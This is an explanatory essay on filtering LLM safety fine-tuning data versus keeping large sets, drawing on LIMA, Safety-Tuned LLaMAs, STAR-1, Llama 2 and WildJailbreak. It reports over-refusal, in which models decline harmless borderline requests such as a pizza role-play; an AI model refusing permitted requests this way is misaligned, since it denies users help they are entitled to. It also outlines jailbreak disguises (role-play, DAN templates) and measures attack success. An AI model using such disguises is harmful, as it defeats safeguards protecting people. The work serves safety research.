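# Filtering Safety Training Data for Relevance Versus Keeping Volume

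## Safety training sets and what filtering takes out of them

A large language model first learns to predict text, most of it from the internet, which does not teach it to refuse a request for burglary tips. Developers teach it to do this by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a much smaller collection of examples that show how it should respond. The examples that teach it to handle harmful requests safely make up its safety set, also called harmlessness data. Some of these examples are low-signal, meaning they teach little because they are off-topic, redundant, ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

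Developers disagree about whether to discard such examples. Some prefer a small, filtered set and would discard most of a large collection if most of it were weak. They argue that a model with broad knowledge of the world needs only a few clear demonstrations of when to decline, and that weak examples dilute or contradict these. Others would keep large collections such as WildJailbreak close to whole and tolerate some noise. They argue that harmful requests come in more subjects, phrasings and disguises than a small set can hold, and that a filter may remove rare but useful examples.

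### How a model learns from safety examples

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example pairs a prompt with the response the model should give, and training makes that response more probable. A safety example might pair a request for a guide to breaking into houses with a polite refusal. Developers usually mix safety examples with general ones, because a model trained only on refusals is likely to refuse other requests too. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) added 100 to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions, so that safety examples made up 0.5% to 9% of the mix.

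The other common format is the preference pair: one prompt with two responses, one of which an annotator has marked as better. People often find it easier to compare two responses than to write a good one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains the model on such pairs directly, where earlier methods first had to train a separate model to score responses. It minimises this quantity:

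$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is an average over all $N$ pairs. $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $p_0(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for a frozen reference model, normally a copy from before DPO began. The score $s(y)$ is positive when training has made a response more probable and negative when it has made it less so. $\beta$, often 0.1, controls how far the model may drift from the reference. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with $\sigma(0) = 1/2$.

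At the first step the two models are identical, so the expression inside $\sigma$ is zero for every pair. Training then raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's effect on the update is weighted by how wrongly the model currently orders it. Suppose the expression inside $\sigma$ has reached 2 for a typical pair, giving it a weight of about 0.12. A similar pair whose labels were accidentally swapped would be at −2 and have a weight of about 0.88, roughly seven times as much. The extra weight helps when the model has the order wrong, but it harms training when the label is wrong.

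Preference datasets also mix safety with other tasks. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes building more than 100,000 pairs covering writing, instruction following and safety.

### Five kinds of low-signal example

Much of what researchers know about weak safety data comes from two public collections. One is Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless set (HH). For its harmless part, crowdworkers tried to get harmful responses from a model, without being given a definition of harm, and then picked the more harmful of two responses. The other is Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), which labels each response for safety and also compares responses with each other.

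The simplest failure is an off-topic prompt. Among the supposedly harmful questions in HH, Bianchi and colleagues found "Why does Breaking Bad suck?", which insults a television series but is not dangerous. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) sorted the crowdworkers' prompts into ten clusters and labeled one "irrelevant". That cluster included a question about the noises dinosaurs made.

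Near-duplicates are on topic but redundant. A model that has learned to decline "How do I steal a bike?" gains little from training on "How can I steal a bicycle?" In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) gathered 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed repeats by comparing shared word sequences, word frequencies and sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. This removed 92% of the instructions, leaving 40,961. An ordinary safety set is probably less redundant, because this pool combined many sources, some of which produced prompts from templates.

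A preference pair can also fail because its two responses are equally safe or equally unsafe. In one HH conversation that Chehbouni and colleagues reproduce, a detective with no leads asks whom to frame for a murder, and both candidate responses go along with the request, so the model learns nothing about declining whichever one the annotator picks. Two polite refusals that differ only in wording have the same defect, though they do less damage. Such pairs are common. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had a language model judge every response in PKU-SafeRLHF and in the single-turn part of HH. It judged 82.2% of the preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in single-turn HH safe. They kept only pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one, so at most about 18% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and 13%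 of the single-turn HH pairs could remain.

Kumar and colleagues describe the PKU-SafeRLHF labels as "effectively inverted", which seems too strong. Annotators there marked the safer of two responses, and the mark can be right even when neither response is safe. The HH figure also needs care because nearly three quarters of HH ranks responses by helpfulness, and the rejected response in a pair about recipes will be safe. Both problems come less from the annotators than from treating a comparison as an absolute safety label. Some developers now guard against this when they build pairs. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a rule for safety data under which the best response must score above 3 on a five-point safety scale and beat the worst by at least one point.

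Labels that are simply wrong are a smaller group. In BeaverTails, a dataset related to PKU-SafeRLHF, someone asks how to hack Amazon to get free books, and the assistant's reply that this cannot be done legally is labeled "unsafe". Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, looked for such errors by comparing each label with those of the most similar texts. They estimated error rates of 4.5% in PKU-SafeRLHF, 7% in BeaverTails and 15% in the harmless part of HH, although people did not verify all of the flagged cases. Some of these apparent errors may be disagreements about policy, so a developer who corrects labels is partly choosing a policy. *CourtGuard* (2026), which judges safety against written rules, overturned a number of PKU-SafeRLHF labels and traced the differences to its stricter standard. Its rules could treat neutrally worded facts as assistance,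 whereas the original annotators asked whether the response had defused the risk.

The last kind is a response that refuses and then complies. For example, a model might say, "I shouldn't help you cheat at the pub quiz. That said, keep your phone under the table and search during the music round." Bianchi and colleagues saw this in the output of Guanaco, an open model, which would warn that buying a gun without a licence might be illegal and then suggest ways to do it. A crude filter that searches for phrases like "I'm sorry" will count such a response as a refusal and keep it, even though it includes the content that a refusal should withhold.

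### What a filter selects for

Papers on data selection often use "quality" as a single term for at least four properties. One is relevance, or whether an example bears on harm at all. The *Breaking Bad* question is irrelevant whatever the response. Another is quality in the narrower sense, or whether the response and label are good. An example can easily have one without the other. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 preferred HH responses and found that 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to answer, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. Many of those prompts were relevant. Another 43.7% of the responses were harmful, and just 11.8% were acceptable refusals or explanations.

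Difficulty is a relation between an example and a particular model. Kumar and colleagues measure it by letting the untrained model answer the prompt and comparing its answer with the two responses in the pair:

$$m = \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^-})$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's own answer, $y^+$ is the safe response, $y^-$ is the unsafe one, and each $e$ is a sentence embedding. The cosine is higher the more alike two embeddings are. A large positive $m$ marks an easy pair, where the model's answer is already closer to the safe response, and a negative $m$ marks a hard one. The score can't show whether a label is right, because swapping the labels on a pair reverses the sign of $m$, which makes a very easy pair with swapped labels look like a very hard one. Kumar and colleagues limited this problem by cleaning their data first and using the score only to order the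 remaining pairs.

Coverage is the number of kinds of harm, phrasing and disguise that a training set contains. Filtering can reduce it even when every discarded example was individually weak. Wang and colleagues handled coverage in a separate stage. They first had GPT-4o score reasoning and answers on three criteria and kept only examples with full marks on all of them, which cut the set from 40,961 examples to 2,368. They then removed examples from over-represented sources and harm categories until 1,000 remained. Crediting the result to "quality" conflates these two steps, which could have opposite effects.

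The size of a training set does not establish whether it was filtered. A thousand examples drawn at random are a small set but not a filtered one, and Wang and colleagues still had 40,961 instructions after filtering out duplicates. The retained fraction, the share of the original set that a filter keeps, measures how strict the filter is but not what it selected for.

### Attack success rate and over-refusal

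The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers harmfully. A lower ASR means a safer model. The prompts may state the harmful request openly (direct) or disguise it to get past the model's training (adversarial), and the same model can score very differently on the two types.

Whether a response counts as harmful depends on the judge. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) instructed a language model to mark a response harmful only if it contained usable help, and to ignore any disclaimers. This catches responses that begin with a refusal and then comply. Their rubric agreed with a human reader on 98.6% of 624 responses, compared with 90.5% for an older rubric. Small differences in attack success rate between papers that use different judges therefore mean little.

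A more basic weakness of ASR is that a model can get a perfect score by refusing every request. Measuring over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, catches this. Researchers usually measure it with borderline prompts, which are harmless but look harmful, such as a question about how to kill weeds. XSTest, a standard test, contains 250 of them. The invented figures below assume 200 harmful and 200 borderline prompts.

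| Invented model | Harmful answers | ASR | Borderline refusals | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 of 200 | 0% | 200 of 200 | 100% |
| Answers everything | 200 of 200 | 100% | 0 of 200 | 0% |
| Usually tells them apart | 10 of 200 | 5% | 16 of 200 | 8% |

The first model scores better on ASR alone, but nobody would deploy it. Real models show the same pattern in milder form. When Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a small early language model, on all of HH, it refused 61% of XSTest's unsafe prompts and 34% of its safe ones. When trained on only the helpful part of HH, it refused almost none of the unsafe prompts.

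Both measures require the model to write actual answers. A DPO run also tracks how often the model ranks the preferred response above the rejected one, but a high rate does not show that the model is safe. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes three attempts at DPO, none of which reversed the model's compliance with harmful requests. It concludes that DPO can fit its training pairs perfectly yet leave behaviour unchanged when the data is scarce and the habit of complying is strong.

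### Controls for a fair comparison

Suppose a developer filters 60,000 examples down to 5,000, trains a model on those and finds it safer than before. The filtering may not be the reason, because any 5,000 of the examples might have worked as well. To check, the developer can train a second model on a size-matched random subset, which here means 5,000 examples drawn at random from the original 60,000. A third model, trained on all 60,000, shows whether the discarded examples were useful.

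To isolate the effect of filtering, the filtered examples should be compared with a random sample from the same collection. Wang and colleagues compared their 1,000 examples with a random 1,000 from SafeChain, a different safety dataset, and with all 40,000 of its examples. Those baselines show how size matters within SafeChain. But if the filtered set does better than the random 1,000, the cause could be the filter, better prompts or the way the responses were written, and the comparison cannot separate them.

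Filtering can also shorten training, which is easy to overlook. An epoch is one pass through the data, and a step is one update of the model's weights on a batch of examples, so a smaller set gets fewer steps over the same number of epochs at the same batch size. Guan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO on 63,094 original PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, and again on the 5,406 that had one safe and one unsafe response. At two epochs and 256 pairs per batch, this works out to about 490 steps for the larger set and 42 for the smaller. They acknowledge that the experiment measures practical scaling under a fixed recipe and does not isolate the effect of data quantity.

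Equalising the steps creates a different imbalance, because the model would have to go through the 5,406 pairs about 23 times to reach 490 updates and might start to memorise them. A large set can therefore look better under equal epochs because the model gets more training, while a small set can look worse under equal steps because the model sees the same pairs too often. Running the comparison with equal epochs and again with equal steps is the only way to tell whether a difference comes from the data or the schedule.

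## The case for a small, filtered safety set

Developers who favour a small safety set argue that a pretrained model has already been trained on a great deal of text about burglary, why people object to it and how people turn down requests. On this view, safety examples only have to show which of the model's possible responses the developer wants, and a few hundred clear demonstrations can be enough. Further examples add little and weak ones make the preferred response less clear, so the developer should choose strictly.

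The case for a small, filtered safety set depends on two claims, that a few examples are enough and that a filter should choose them. These claims need separate evidence, and the evidence for the first is much better than the evidence for the second.

### What fine-tuning draws out of a pretrained model

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known statement of this view. According to its Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. Alignment, the paper's term for training a model to serve its users well, then teaches it only "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with them. If that is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

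They tested the hypothesis by fine-tuning LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 1,000 examples, and called the result LIMA. They took 400 examples from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They used a Stack Exchange answer only if it had a score of at least 10 from the site's users and was not very short, very long, written in the first person or dependent on other answers.

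Crowdworkers generally preferred LIMA's responses to those of a model trained from the same LLaMA on 52,000 examples. They rated LIMA's responses equal to or better than those of GPT-4, the strongest model of the time, in 43% of cases. A smaller experiment supports the hypothesis more directly. LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no conversations, yet 45.2% of its turns in test conversations were rated excellent. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 sample conversations to the training set, 76.1% were rated excellent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The added conversations probably prompted the model to use an ability it already had, since 30 examples are unlikely to have taught it how to converse.

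Bianchi and colleagues put hateful or controversial claims to a model trained only on general instructions. It gave safe answers when asked whether it agreed with a claim, but unsafe ones when told to write an argument for the same claim. The model could already express the objection, but it did not do so when the request was phrased as an instruction.

The hypothesis fits some parts of safety better than others. A model may well learn how to decline politely from a handful of examples, because that is a matter of style. But which requests to decline is a matter of policy, and a model can't learn its developer's policy from pretraining, since the internet contains both people who think lock-picking lessons are harmless and people who think they are irresponsible. This hardly matters for a request to help with a murder, which almost everyone would refuse. It matters more for requests that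 people disagree about, where a developer may need many examples to show which ones the model should decline.

### Quality, diversity and quantity in LIMA

Zhou and colleagues also tried to find out why so few examples had worked. They trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different sets, usually of 2,000 examples, and had ChatGPT grade how helpful its responses were on a scale from 1 to 6.

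"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the effect of data quality by comparing 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples with 2,000 unfiltered ones. The filtered set scored about half a point higher. The filter is the likely cause because the two sets had the same source and size, and few of the safety experiments are this well controlled. However, the filter selected for length and style as well as users' votes, so some of the improvement may reflect tidier formatting.

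To test the effect of diversity, the study compared the filtered Stack Exchange set with 2,000 wikiHow articles, which were also well written but all answered "how to" questions. The model trained on Stack Exchange did significantly better, though the study acknowledges that the two sites differ in other ways.

To test quantity, Zhou and colleagues kept doubling the filtered Stack Exchange set until it was 16 times its starting size, but the scores did not improve. Every doubling added questions from the same sites, chosen by the same rules, so the plateau does not prove that less is more, although people often cite it as proof. Zhou and colleagues conclude that quantity does little unless the prompts also become more diverse. That conclusion is compatible with keeping a large safety set, because the reason to keep one is that it includes subjects and ways of disguising harmful requests that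 a small set lacks.

Zhou and colleagues also did not compare 2,000 filtered examples with the whole unfiltered pool they came from, which is the comparison a developer with a large collection would most like to see. Their results suggest that a developer who can train on only 2,000 examples should filter, but not whether one who can train on the whole pool should discard the rest. Even with that comparison, the question would remain open for safety, because the grades measured helpfulness.

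### Thirteen safety examples

Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training prompts were toxic or malicious. Zhou and colleagues wrote careful responses to them that declined all or part of the request and explained why. The finished model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. The attack success rate on those 10 was therefore 40%.

Ten prompts are far too few to estimate that rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval for the share of safe responses runs from about 31% to 83%. Zhou and colleagues also did not train a version without the 13 examples, so it is unknown how much of the safe behaviour came from them.

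LIMA refused to give out a celebrity's address, but it did worse when a prompt left the malicious intent implicit. One user was tired of a neighbour's barking dog and wanted to slip something into its food that would "look natural". LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. Its pretraining data covered most of the internet and surely included the idea that drugging other people's pets is wrong. The model therefore probably had the knowledge, but 13 safety examples were not enough to make it apply that knowledge here.

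Zhou and colleagues concede that LIMA is less robust than commercial products and that an adversarial prompt can often lead to a weak response. They add that writing LIMA's training examples takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale up. LIMA is good evidence that a small set can make a model helpful, but on safety it mostly shows that 13 safety examples are not enough.

### A few hundred safety examples among 20,000

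Bianchi and colleagues tested how many safety examples are enough by training a separate model on each of six amounts, from 100 to 2,000. They read 50 responses to malicious instructions from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained without any safety examples, and 44 were unsafe. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. A larger LLaMA and Falcon, a model from a different developer, showed similar patterns.

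Adding safety examples barely reduced the models' general ability. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, the score was 77.16 with no safety examples and 77.09 with 2,000. Bianchi and colleagues also gave each model 50 borderline prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" However, over-refusal rose with the number of safety examples, and the model trained with 2,000 over-refused on more than half of the prompts.

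The results from Bianchi and colleagues are probably the best historical argument for a small safety set. Most of the safety benefit had arrived by 1,000 examples, and the next thousand made the model noticeably worse at telling harmless requests from harmful ones when they used similar words. But the number of examples may not be the cause. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training set had too few harmless prompts that looked harmful. A model that has seen the word "shoot" only in requests it should refuse may also refuse a photographer's request. A larger set with more of these harmless prompts might have avoided the problem.

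The experiment provides much less evidence about filtering, because Bianchi and colleagues picked their 2,000 questions at random. The questions came from an Anthropic collection in which hired workers had tried to provoke harmful responses. Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo to turn each question into an instruction and write a safe response. They then reviewed the responses by hand and replaced the weak ones, keeping the prompts. A filter would have discarded both the prompt and the response. Developers deciding whether to keep or discard a weak example sometimes overlook the option of repairing it.

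Bianchi and colleagues also found a sign that small sets generalise poorly. They trained some models on safety questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", and others on the same requests phrased as instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." Models trained only on questions complied with harmful instructions more often. If a change in grammar weakens the protection, a role-play or a coded message would probably weaken it more, but Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct prompts. They expected expert attackers to find ways around their models. The estimate of 500 to 1,000 examples therefore covers only openly harmful requests, and it comes from models that are now several years old.

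### From 529,816 prompts to 1,000

Wang and colleagues tested filtering more directly with STAR-1, a safety set they designed for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. They kept only a tiny fraction of the data they started with.

| Stage | Prompts left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Collection from 18 sources | 529,816 | 100% |
| Removal of near-duplicates | 40,961 | 7.7% |
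| Full marks on three criteria | 2,368 | 0.45% |
| Balancing | 1,000 | 0.19% |

After removing near-duplicates, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, sort the prompts into eight categories of harm, such as self-harm and privacy. They left out prompts that fitted none of the eight, which went into a category called "Other". Some of these were harmless, but others were borderline and among the hardest prompts, such as political questions that countries handle differently.

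They then wrote a short policy for each category. For instance, the privacy policy requires the model to refuse to reveal someone's address. They gave each prompt and its policy to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which wrote a chain of thought citing the relevant rules, followed by an answer. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 10 on three criteria: whether the reasoning and answer were safe, whether they applied the relevant policy rules and no others, and whether the reasoning was logical and led to the answer.

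The second criterion, policy relevance, checks whether DeepSeek-R1 cites unnecessary rules in its response, not whether the prompt is relevant to safety. A request for help with identity theft is clearly relevant to safety, but the example still fails if the response cites a rule it doesn't need. The other two criteria also grade text that DeepSeek-R1 wrote, so the filter is good for finding clean demonstrations. It is a wasteful way to choose prompts, because many of those it discarded might have passed with a second attempt at the response.

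For the balancing step, Wang and colleagues computed for each example $x$

$$p_s(x) = \frac{N_s(x)}{N}, \qquad p_c(x) = \frac{N_c(x)}{N}, \qquad P(x) = p_s(x)\,p_c(x)$$

$N$ is the number of examples still in the set, $N_s(x)$ is the number that share $x$'s source, and $N_c(x)$ is the number that share its category of harm. The product applies only if neither share is below its average. Otherwise $P(x)$ is zero. They repeatedly removed the example with the highest $P$ until 1,000 remained. They call $P$ a discard probability, although the rule involves no chance.

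Suppose that 600 of the 2,368 examples come from one source and 500 belong to one category. An example in both groups has $P = 0.253 \times 0.211$, or about 0.05, and is an early candidate for removal. An example from a source that contributed only 20 has a below-average $p_s$, so its $P$ is zero and it stays, however common its category. The rule protects small sources and rare categories. It can't protect an unusual phrasing or disguise inside a large group, because all examples with the same source and category have the same $P$. It also can't restore examples that the scoring step removed, and Wang and colleagues note that some categories had few high-scoring examples.

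### Safety gains and refusals of harmless requests

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on the 1,000 examples. The models had between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, and DeepSeek had trained all of them to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Fine-tuning took only 40 updates, which ran in 45 minutes on eight graphics cards for the 8-billion-parameter model. They measured the safety rate, the share of responses to harmful prompts that an automatic judge classified as safe (100% minus the attack success rate). Averaged over four tests, the safety rate rose from 35.8% to 90.3% for the smallest model and from 68.4% to 96.1% for the largest. The average gain was 40 percentage points, and scores on mathematics, science and programming fell by only 1.1 points on average.

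These are large effects for so little training, and they fit the idea that fine-tuning mainly brings out what a model can already do. The training also increased over-refusal. Two of the STAR-1 models averaged 68.9% on XSTest, where a full answer to a harmless prompt counts as one and a partial refusal as a half.

To reduce refusals of harmless requests, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o turn each of the 1,000 harmful requests into a harmless one that resembled it. "How to break into a house?" might become "How to break into a locked Excel spreadsheet?" DeepSeek-R1 answered the new requests, and GPT-4o kept the 915 examples that were safe, well reasoned and fully helpful. The researchers added 100, 500 or all 915 of these to the training set. The average XSTest score rose to 78.1%, and the average safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

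They describe the loss of safety as modest, but the share of harmful answers rose from 6.0% to 9.7%, an increase of about 60%. The models also still lost more than a fifth of the available marks on harmless prompts. The remedy nearly doubles the size of the set when a developer uses all 915 examples. A thousand refusals may be enough to make a model decline harmful requests, but it will also decline some harmless ones.

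### Separating the filter from the reasoning

Wang and colleagues attribute STAR-1's success to its policy-based reasoning and strict filter. To support this, they trained the two smallest models on three alternatives, the two SafeChain baselines and a second set of 1,000 examples from their own pool. This second set, which they call medium-scoring, had an average score of 7.7 out of 10. The table gives safety rates in percent. The adversarial columns cover one of the four tests, a set of 250 disguised prompts from WildJailbreak.

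| Training set | Average, 1.5B model | Average, 7B model | Adversarial, 1.5B model | Adversarial, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 35.8 | 45.4 | 53.2 | 50.0 |
| SafeChain, random 1,000 | 66.1 | 67.1 | 74.8 | 63.6 |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3 | 70.6 | 72.0 | 69.2 |
| STAR-1, medium-scoring 1,000 | 76.0 | 83.9 | 70.4 | 74.0 |
| STAR-1, high-scoring 1,000 | 90.3 | 93.3 | 84.8 | 87.6 |

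The high-scoring set beats the medium-scoring one by 14.3 points on the smaller model and 9.4 on the larger. This is the best evidence in the paper for filtering, since both sets are the same size and come from the same pipeline. The comparison shows that GPT-4o's scores track something useful, but it doesn't measure how far the high-scoring set would beat a random 1,000 from the pool. A developer who doesn't filter would get that kind of sample, with a mixture of high, medium and low scores.

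The comparison with SafeChain looks more dramatic, because models trained on STAR-1's 1,000 examples scored about 20 points higher than models trained on SafeChain's 40,000. Too little training can't explain SafeChain's result. If Wang and colleagues used their default settings, training on SafeChain took about 1,560 updates, compared with 40 for STAR-1. But SafeChain's chains of thought are less detailed than STAR-1's and do not cite explicit policies, which may explain part of the gap.

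Another of their experiments suggests how much the reasoning matters. They removed the chains of thought from STAR-1 but kept the same 1,000 prompts and answers. The average safety rate fell from 90.3% to 54.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 93.3% to 79.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Both drops were larger than the drop from switching to medium-scoring examples. On the smaller model, the most strictly filtered prompts with answers alone did worse than 1,000 random SafeChain examples, which scored 66.1%. Much of STAR-1's lead over SafeChain could therefore come from the way DeepSeek-R1 wrote the responses.

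Ordinary chat models, which answer without a chain of thought, showed the opposite pattern. Wang and colleagues trained three that had already had safety training, and each did better on STAR-1 with the reasoning removed. An 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 97.7% when trained on the bare answers and 91.4% when trained on the full examples. The quality of an example therefore depends on the model being trained, and a filter that favors well-argued policy citations is partly selecting for reasoning that chat models do better without.

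The lead also varied between tests. On WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, the high-scoring set beat the full SafeChain set by only 1.6 points on the smaller model and 4.1 on the larger. With 370 prompts, a gap of 1.6 points could easily be chance. On WildJailbreak, the adversarial test, the lead was much larger, at 12.8 and 18.4 points, which counts against the claim that a small set can't prepare a model for disguised requests. However, WildJailbreak was also one of STAR-1's 18 sources. Wang and colleagues removed training prompts that closely resembled test prompts, but the test still used a familiar family of disguises, so it doesn't measure how the models would handle a new one.

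### The missing run on the unfiltered pool

STAR-1's own pool of 40,961 examples would be a fairer baseline than SafeChain, because it has the same kind of reasoning as the filtered set, from the same model and under the same policies.

Neither the main results nor the appendix of the 2025 version includes a model trained on the full pool. Wang and colleagues offer the pool for download on their project page, but the five models they list there were all trained on the 1,000-example set. STAR-1 shows that a small filtered set can work very well, but without a model trained on the full pool, or on a random 1,000 examples from it, it does not show that filtering made the set better than the pool.

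Wang and colleagues justify their strictness partly by analogy with mathematical reasoning, where other researchers had trained strong models on as few as 817 carefully chosen examples. But the evidence on reasoning data is less one-sided than the analogy suggests. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a large study of how to build such data, includes the controls that STAR-1 lacks. The team generated 63,200 answers, applied various filters, and trained on 31,600 of the examples that passed each filter, on a random 31,600, and on the whole set. The random sample beat every filter in mathematics, while the best filter in science was the one that kept the longest answers. Across subjects, using the whole set worked about as well as any filter, so the final recipe does not filter answers.

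The result does not carry over directly to safety. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem may still contain mostly sound reasoning, while a response that explains how to steal a car demonstrates the behaviour the developer wants to prevent. The result does weaken the assumption that strictly grading responses must help. *OpenThoughts* also reports that some of its largest gains came from choosing better sources and filtering the questions, whereas STAR-1's scoring step mostly assesses the responses.

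Evidence from general fine-tuning data is more favourable to filtering. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and web search, compares three versions of one collection. The strictest filter kept 1.145 million examples, 44.9% fewer than the least processed version, and gave the best average over six tests. It scored only slightly higher than a looser filter that kept 1.833 million examples (68.83 against 67.98), and scores on some individual tests fell. The comparison also lacked a random subset of the same size. The strictest version was still more than a thousand times the size of STAR-1, so a developer can accept the case for filtering and still keep a large set.

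## The case for keeping a large safety set

Most developers who keep large safety sets accept that a model can learn from a few examples to refuse openly harmful requests. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), a study of reasoning models, supports this view. It reports that adding as few as 50 of STAR-1's 1,000 examples to the training data gave a low attack success rate. These developers worry more about disguised requests. Someone who wants to break into a house can ask for lock-picking instructions in a scene from a crime novel or in the comments of a computer program. A model that refuses the plain question may still answer the disguised one.

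Developers who favor keeping a large safety set argue that a few common kinds of harmful request make up most of the total, while many rare kinds make up the rest. Attackers look for the rare kinds because the model has been trained on the fewest examples of them. An example that looks odd or weak may be the only one of its kind in the set, so these developers would rather keep it.

### How long the tail is

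Suppose that a particular disguise appears in a share $p$ of a large collection. A random sample of $n$ examples misses it completely with probability

$$P(\text{missed}) = (1-p)^n$$

If one example in 2,000 uses a particular disguise, a random sample of 1,000 will miss it about 61% of the time, while a random sample of 60,000 will contain about 30 cases. A filter could do better than random sampling by looking for rare examples, or worse by favouring typical ones.

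*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), the paper that introduced WildJailbreak, reports 5,688 distinct tactics for disguising harmful requests in 16,854 prompts from real chatbot logs, such as opening with a content warning or presenting the harm as a joke. The average prompt combined about six tactics, while a sample of 500 prompts from HH averaged fewer than two. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the study kept only chatbot prompts that had already defeated a lightly trained model. Still, 5,688 tactics can form about 16 million pairs, and no safety set will contain them all, so even a very large set works only if the model generalises from the disguises it was trained on.

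Safety sets can be narrow in subject as well. In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) sorted the prompts in six such sets by type of harm and found that most concerned violent crime, non-violent crime or sexual content. They argue that a model trained on such a set is poorly prepared to handle other types of harm.

### Six versions of Llama 2

Meta ran an early test of this argument in 2023, while it was building the chat model Llama 2. Its researchers fine-tuned six copies of the pretrained model, each on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples and a different share of about 100,000 safety examples: 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100%. They then scored the copies' responses for safety and helpfulness, using two reward models trained to predict the preferences of Meta's annotators.

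The average safety score rose substantially as the safety data grew, and average helpfulness stayed level. The worst responses are more relevant to the long-tail argument, since a good average can hide a few very unsafe responses. Very low safety scores became rarer with each addition and gradually disappeared. If the first 1,000 examples had taught the model everything, the other 99,000 would have made little difference to these scores.

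The extra data also made the model more cautious. On ordinary prompts, false refusals rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight, which hardly matters. On 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe, they rose from 15% to 27%. In one test, the researchers asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. The version trained on half the safety data accepted and insulted New York pizza, and its reply scored 0.81 for helpfulness. The version trained on all of it declined, saying that such opinions were inappropriate in a professional setting, and scored 0.04. Average helpfulness stayed level, so it did not reveal losses like this one.

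The safety gains may also look larger than they were. Annotators working for Meta supplied both the safety examples and the preferences used to train the safety reward model, so a higher score from that model may partly reflect a closer match to the annotators' style.

### From 2,000 to 60,000 WildJailbreak examples

WildJailbreak contains about 262,000 examples in four parts. Two parts contain harmful requests, direct in one and disguised in the other, and the remaining two contain harmless requests that resemble them. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* mixed different amounts of this data with 150,000 general examples and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on each mixture.

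The table gives some of the results in percent. The direct requests come from HarmBench, a standard safety test. The "Do Anything Now" (DAN) test combines HarmBench requests with jailbreak templates that people shared online. The last two columns use WildJailbreak's disguised test prompts, first the harmful ones and then the harmless ones.

| Safety examples | Direct ASR | DAN ASR | Disguised ASR | Harmless disguised prompts refused |
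|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2 | 74.7 | 72.5 | 0.4 |
| 2,000, all four parts | 6.9 | 33.7 | 9.5 | 8.8 |
| 10,000, all four parts | 5.0 | 24.7 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 20,000, all four parts | 4.4 | 23.0 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 40,000, all four parts | 4.4 | 12.3 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| 60,000, all four parts | 2.5 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 60,000, direct only | 0.6 | 46.3 | 57.0 | 0.8 |
| 60,000, disguised only | 15.7 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

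The first 2,000 examples were nearly enough for direct requests. They cut the number of harmful answers from 110 to 11 out of 159, and the next 58,000 examples only brought it down to 4. This agrees with what Bianchi and colleagues found for direct prompts. Adding more examples helped for longer on the DAN test, where a third of the attacks still worked after 2,000 examples and the rate kept falling until about 40,000. The slight rise after that, six prompts out of 300, is probably due to chance.

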